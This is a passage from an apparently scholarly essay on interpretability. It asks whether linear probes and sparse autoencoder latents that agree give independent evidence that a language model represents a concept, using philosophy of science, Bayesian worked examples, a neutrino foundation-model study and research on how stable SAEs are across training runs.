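In a later paper, Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, distinguish two meanings of independence. Two methods may rely on different materials or theories. Alternatively, their results may be statistically independent once we know whether the hypothesis is true. Only statistical independence of this kind guarantees that agreement strengthens the case. If $H$ is the hypothesis and $E_1$ and $E_2$ are the two results, the likelihood ratios then multiply:

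$$\frac{P(E_1, E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_1, E_2 \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(E_1 \mid H)}{P(E_1 \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(E_2 \mid H)}{P(E_2 \mid \text{not } H)}$$

If each result favours $H$, each ratio is above 1, so their product is larger than either one.

Methods that look different can fail this condition. In the 1950s and 1960s, cell biologists saw a new structure inside bacteria, which they named the mesosome. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, after preserving the bacteria in several ways, and biochemists later purified it and studied its function. Most scientists now think mesosomes were an artefact, partly because of what they saw after preserving bacteria in newer ways.

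A probe and a latent read the same activations, so a peculiarity of the chosen layer or token affects both. They usually depend on the same labels too. Choosing the latent closest in direction to the probe is very similar to the calibration that worries Stegenga.

Both methods also assume that the concept corresponds to a direction. Stegenga and Menon consider a shared assumption a problem only if it is controversial. The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis is controversial, so agreement between two linear readouts is poor evidence that the model stores the concept as a single direction.

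Some independence remains, because the SAE's dictionary is complete before anyone looks at the labels. Choosing one latent out of 16,384 uses at most 14 bits of information from them, since $2^{14} = 16{,}384$, whereas a probe on Gemma-2-2B fits 2,304 weights to the same labels. Choosing a latent is therefore much less likely to fit noise, and if the latent matches the concept on new examples of the same kind, the match is probably real. But 14 bits are still enough to pick out the latent that tracks a shortcut, since a shortcut is a real regularity in the data rather than noise.

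Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between two nearly identical measurements shows reliability, agreement between two very different ones shows validity, and most cases fall in between. Agreement between two SAEs that differ only in their random seed mostly shows reliability. A probe and a latent chosen with the same labels are more independent, and a probe and an experiment on the model's behaviour are more independent still.

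Campbell and Fiske require discriminant validity as well as convergence, which means that a measure should correlate less with measures of other traits than with other measures of its own trait. They illustrate a failure of this requirement with a 1934 study of schoolchildren. The children's ratings of each other's courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74, but the courtesy ratings had a correlation of only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings evidently depended much more on the method than on the trait being rated.

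Researchers could run the same check on probes and latents by testing each chosen latent on the labels for other concepts. The latent for sports news should agree with the sports probe more than with the business news probe. The text-length latent from the 113-task study did well on three different news topics. It would have seemed to agree with the probe on each task separately, but it would have failed this check.

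### Shared errors and missing latents

If the two classifiers' errors were independent, a mistake by one would not make a mistake by the other more likely. The clearest evidence against independence is that both methods found the same shortcuts, such as punctuation in the ChatGPT task and formatting instructions in Anthropic's study.

Agreement can also occur by chance, as it did in the SAEs with frozen random decoders. A researcher who required only that some latent in a large dictionary reach a certain accuracy would accept many chance matches.

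Comparing the two methods' mistakes can reveal a shared source of error that isn't visible in their overall scores. If each classifier is wrong on 10% of inputs and the mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 1%. If both are wrong on 8%, they share a source of error, which could be a shortcut, incorrect labels or examples that are difficult for any method. Reading the inputs that both get wrong would help identify the cause.

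Probes and sparse autoencoder latents can also disagree about a concept that the model does represent. Absorption, as with "short", is the best-documented case. Splitting is another, as with "weekend" and the latents for single days.

Even if the rule applies to whole concepts rather than single words, it would make whether Gemma-2-2B represents "starts with S" depend on which SAE the researcher used. The main latent for S had an F1 score of 0.81 despite missing "short", which may count as agreement. But some of the sparse ReLU SAEs for the same model had no latent for the whole letter.

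### A worked example with probabilities

Bayes' theorem shows how much these problems matter. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is as likely as not to represent a concept. If it does, a probe succeeds with probability 0.95 and a latent matches with probability 0.7. If it doesn't, the probe succeeds with probability 0.6, because correlates are common, and a latent matches with probability 0.4. These numbers are invented, but they reflect the pattern in the studies above, in which probes seldom miss information that is present and both methods often succeed for the wrong reason.

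If the two results are independent in Stegenga and Menon's statistical sense, the probability that the model represents the concept after both succeed is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.3325}{0.4525} \approx 0.73$$

The same calculation gives the other three cases:

| Probe succeeds | Latent matches | Chance of this result if represented | Chance if not represented | Probability of representation |
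|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.665 | 0.24 | 0.73 |
| yes | no | 0.285 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| no | yes | 0.035 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| no | no | 0.015 | 0.24 | 0.06 |

The probe's success alone gives the claim a probability of 0.61. A matching latent raises that by about 0.12, which is useful evidence but still leaves about a one in four chance that the claim is wrong.

Now suppose the two methods can share a shortcut. If the model does not represent the concept and the probe has succeeded anyway, the data probably contain a shortcut, and some latent may well track it. Say this raises the chance of a matching latent from 0.4 to 0.65. The probability after agreement is then

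$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.7}{0.95 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.65} = \frac{0.665}{1.055} \approx 0.63$$

which is barely above the 0.61 from the probe alone. If the chance of a shared shortcut were so high that this figure exceeded 0.7, finding a matching latent would actually lower the probability. Stegenga and Menon prove that this can happen in general: two results that each support a hypothesis can support it less together than one of them does alone, even when the methods rely on different materials and theories.

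For the disagreement in the second row of the table, the probability that the model represents the concept is 0.44. This is mild evidence against representation, and far too weak to justify saying that the model lacks the concept. The probability also depends on how often SAEs miss concepts that the model represents. If SAEs have a matching latent for only 50% of those concepts instead of 70%, the probability rises to 0.57. Absorption, splitting and poor dictionaries all raise it in this way.

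An experiment on the model can provide much stronger evidence. Suppose researchers remove the probe's direction from the activations, and the model's behaviour has a 0.8 probability of changing as predicted if the model represents the concept and a 0.1 probability if it doesn't. If this result is independent of the others, the probability that the model represents the concept is 0.93 after a successful probe and a successful ablation. It is still 0.86 when no latent matches, so an ablation can outweigh the missing latent.

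These calculations treat a second method as valuable mainly because it is independent of the first. Schupbach, a philosopher of science, finds such probabilistic accounts unsatisfactory and proposes an explanatory one, in which a second method is valuable when it can rule out a rival explanation for the first result. A latent chosen with the same labels does little to rule out a shortcut, because a shortcut would explain its success too. Testing the probe on data with the shortcut removed would do much more, even though it uses only one method.

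### Conditions that require use

Some philosophers have proposed conditions for representation that do not mention SAEs at all. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks when a probe has found a real representation of a linguistic property, such as whether a noun is singular or plural. Harding gives three criteria:

- Information: the pattern of activations carries information about the property.
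- Use: the model uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it must be possible, at least in principle, for the activations to represent the property wrongly.

A successful probe is evidence only for the information criterion. A matching latent is further evidence for the same criterion, so agreement between the two doesn't test the other criteria. In the first-letter experiments, however, the ablation is evidence of use, and the attempts to swap one letter's latent for another are evidence of misrepresentation, because the model often gave the wrong letter.

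The misrepresentation criterion helps explain the problem with the punctuation latent. Suppose the latent fires on a human-written text that ends in a full stop. It is wrong about this text if it represents "written by ChatGPT", but right if it represents a full stop. Its activity is the same either way, so only its effect on the model could show which description is correct, and nobody has tested that effect.

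*Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that Harding's criteria depend on a particular task, so the same activations may represent a property in one task but not in another. This makes claims about representation less general and therefore less useful as explanations. The paper also argues that misrepresentation is not needed as a test for representation. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) likewise finds the misrepresentation criterion redundant for beliefs, but keeps counterparts of Harding's information and use criteria. It adds coherence and uniformity, which have no counterpart for linguistic properties in general. All three works agree that information must affect what the model does to count as a representation, a requirement that the agreement rule omits.

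Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Position*, using the theory of causal inference. They sort questions about a model into three levels. The lowest level, association, covers correlations between activations and behaviour. The next, intervention, covers what happens when researchers change the activations. The highest, counterfactual, covers single cases, such as which change would have made the model refuse a prompt that got past its safety training. Evidence at one level does not support claims at a higher one.

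The main example is refusal. If a probe predicts from the activations whether a model will refuse a request, researchers may say that refusal is decodable at that layer, but not yet that the model represents it there, because an earlier layer might encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. The success of an SAE latent or of its description is also evidence of an association, so adding a latent to a probe does not raise the evidence to the next level.

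Interventions also have limits. Joshi and colleagues note that changing refusal on the tested prompts does not show that an intervention acts on the model's only refusal mechanism, or that it would work on new jailbreaks. An effective intervention may also act on something other than the intended concept, as the jailbreak defence built on position latents did. Researchers therefore need to check what a direction represents even after an intervention on it succeeds, as well as whether the model uses a direction that a probe finds.

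If positive sentiment and a certain topic always occur together in the data, neither sparse autoencoder features nor linear probes can show which of them a direction represents. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet, because only one is magnetised. Adding more methods that depend on the same data doesn't help, just as weighing the filings on another scale wouldn't show which one is magnetised.

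### The neutrino protocol

The authors of the neutrino study turned similar ideas into a fixed procedure. Their model, PolarBERT, reads the light pulses that neutrinos and other particles produce in IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice, and estimates the direction each particle came from. Researchers can measure concepts such as brightness exactly, and the data are simulated, so they also know each particle's true direction. The SAE has 1,024 latents. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* requires three kinds of evidence before it calls a latent causal:

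- Association. The latent must separate events with the property from events without it, with an AUROC of at least 0.75. The team then tests the chosen latent on new events without choosing again.
- Selectivity. The team matches positive and negative events on quantities that could explain the result, such as the number of pulses, the total brightness and the true direction. The latent must still separate them.
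- Causal relevance. Removing the latent, or writing in a value from another kind of event, must change the model's output. The effect must be at least two standard deviations above the average for control latents that fire about equally often.

The selectivity test rejected most candidates. Top examples alone could be misleading. Among the strongest 1% of one latent's activations, events consisting mostly of likely noise were 19 times as common as in the data overall. An automatic description based on those activations might have looked convincing, even though the latent's AUROC was only 0.66.

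The table compares three latents. "Clean" events contain very few pulses that the detector marks as auxiliary, meaning they are more likely to be noise. The last column shows how much the model's error in estimating direction grew when the team removed each latent.

| Latent | AUROC | AUROC after matching | Change in direction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright, clean events | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.03° |
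| Mostly auxiliary events | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.00° |
| Brightness | 0.53 | 0.52 | 10.9° to 15.0° |

The latents that matched a concept had almost no effect on the estimated direction, whereas replacing the whole activation with an average one changed it by about 56 degrees. The brightness latent had a large effect, although it barely separated bright events from dim ones. Its average activation rises with brightness, but both raising and lowering it from its natural value made the direction estimates worse. How well a latent classifies a concept is therefore not a reliable guide to how much it affects the output.

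Principal component analysis (PCA) found a direction in the model's activations that separates clean events from the rest with an AUROC of 0.85. The team takes this as evidence that the structure is in the activations and not just in the SAE. This is arguably a better kind of agreement than a match between a probe and a latent, since neither PCA nor the SAE used labels. However, the part of the model that estimates direction made almost no use of this structure.

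The team then trained a new output on the same activations to predict the size of the model's direction error. Removing the latent for bright, clean events raised the predicted error by about a third, and this held for all four SAEs, each trained with a different seed. The same latent was therefore irrelevant to one output and important to another, which supports Harding's view that use depends on the task. But the team added the second output themselves, so this result shows that the information was available, not that the original model used it.

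A linear probe identified events with large direction errors with an AUROC of 0.925, but no single latent passed the tests. A classifier that used five simple measurements of each event reached only 0.787, so the probe picked up information that those measurements don't contain. This information was also useful for filtering events. When the team kept only the fifth of events with the smallest errors predicted by the new output, the median error fell from 51.3 degrees to about 3.2.

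The agreement rule would have ruled out saying that the model represents its own direction error. That caution would have been reasonable for the original output, because the team found no sign that it uses this information. But the latents' failure did not show this lack of use, since the new output could use the same information very well. Only the tests of use could distinguish the two outputs.

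### Matching a concept to a group of latents

A natural improvement is to compare the probe with a group of latents. This would remove many false disagreements that come from splitting. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, propose such a method for SAEs trained on image models. They treat each latent as either on or off and build a group in steps:

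1. Choose the latent that best matches the labelled positives.
2. Set aside the positives on which it fires.
3. Choose the latent that best matches the remaining positives, and count the concept as present whenever any latent in the group fires.
4. Repeat until another latent would no longer improve the F1 score.

In the earlier example, the concept is "weekend" and each latent detects a single day perfectly. The Saturday latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. With the Saturdays set aside, the Sunday latent best matches the remaining examples, and the two latents together have an F1 score of 1. Choosing the two latents with the highest individual scores might instead select two latents for Saturday.

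However, searching for groups of latents makes chance matches more likely. A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains more than 700 billion groups of three. The stepwise search tests only a tiny fraction of them, but it still has many more ways to fit the labels than a search for one latent. Klotz and colleagues found that larger dictionaries scored higher partly for this reason, so they subtract the score that the same search achieves with an untrained SAE of the same size.

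They also tested whether the groups respond to the right attribute, using pairs of synthetic images that differ in just one attribute, such as a bird whose belly is plain in one image and striped in the other. In the second image, the latents matched to "striped" should turn on and those matched to "plain" should turn off. The two measures correlated positively overall, but larger dictionaries tended to match the labels better and respond to these changes worse. Better agreement with human labels can therefore come with a weaker link to the concept. Because the test changes the image rather than the activations, it can show what the latents respond to but not whether the model uses them.

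A group of latents can also stop matching a concept when the input changes slightly. Some of the latents active on "shovel" may turn off on "yellow shovel", as Bolik and colleagues found with added adjectives. If an SAE keeps a fixed number of latents active, some must turn off whenever new ones turn on. A group chosen on simple examples may therefore miss the concept in a longer description.

The neutrino study shows how large the groups may have to be. It measured how well latents predict continuous properties of an event's shape using $R^2$, the share of variation explained. For how closely an event resembles a straight line, the best single latent reached 0.12 and all 1,024 latents together reached 0.53. Reaching 90% of the full dictionary's $R^2$ took 128 latents for this property and 32 for the event's duration. The search added latents one by one, so smaller groups might exist. But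 a match that needs an eighth of the dictionary is hardly different from an ordinary dense probe, so its agreement with the linear probe is weak evidence that the SAE has isolated the concept.

### Stability across training runs

Agreement with a latent is also weaker evidence if the latent would not appear in another training run. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs twice, once to maximize the overall similarity of the encoder rows and once to maximize that of the decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

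By this standard, two SAEs with 131,000 latents each, trained on Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their latents. Two smaller SAEs trained on Pythia-160M shared 42%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the latents appeared in only one. Longer training increased the overlap and larger dictionaries reduced it. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty were more stable than those that keep a fixed number of latents active.

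A latent that appears in only one run can still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with 86.5% accuracy. The most similar latent in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of about 0.1. The model presumably handles these abbreviations the same way whichever SAE a researcher trains. The latents that fired most often usually had counterparts in every run, while the rarest had none, so when a concept is rare, a missing latent is especially weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

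Training several SAEs reduces this problem. If each run has a 40% chance of producing a latent for some rare concept, and the runs are independent, five runs have a 92% chance of producing at least one. But more runs also make a chance match more likely, so a researcher should report how many runs contain a match and compare the result with that from the same number of random dictionaries.

Consistency across runs seems to be related to accuracy. Choi and colleagues compared several dictionary-learning methods on artificial data with known features. Methods that learned similar dictionaries in different runs also tended to recover the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. For activation strengths, the correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.99. On activations from real language and image models, their own method was more consistent than the average of six SAE designs, by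 17.6% for the dictionary and 35.9% for the strengths. This is promising, but greater consistency on a real model doesn't prove that the directions are the ones the model uses. For example, principal component analysis gives the same directions every time, whether or not the model uses them as separate features.

Replication also provides less evidence when the runs vary less. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in the Gemma Scope collection started from the same random seed. Similar latents in SAEs for neighbouring layers may therefore be partly due to the shared seed. Training more SAEs on the same activations cannot rule out a shortcut in the labels, because each new SAE may have a latent for the shortcut.

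The neutrino team looked for latents with the same role across SAEs, rather than the same direction. All four SAEs had a latent for bright, clean events, and in three of them it passed every selectivity test. The latent for events with mostly auxiliary pulses passed all the available tests in only one SAE, and another SAE had no such latent. However, all four contained more than 100 latents whose activity rose steadily with the share of auxiliary pulses. Removing the whole group lowered the predicted error in every SAE, so the new output used this information even where no single latent matched it.
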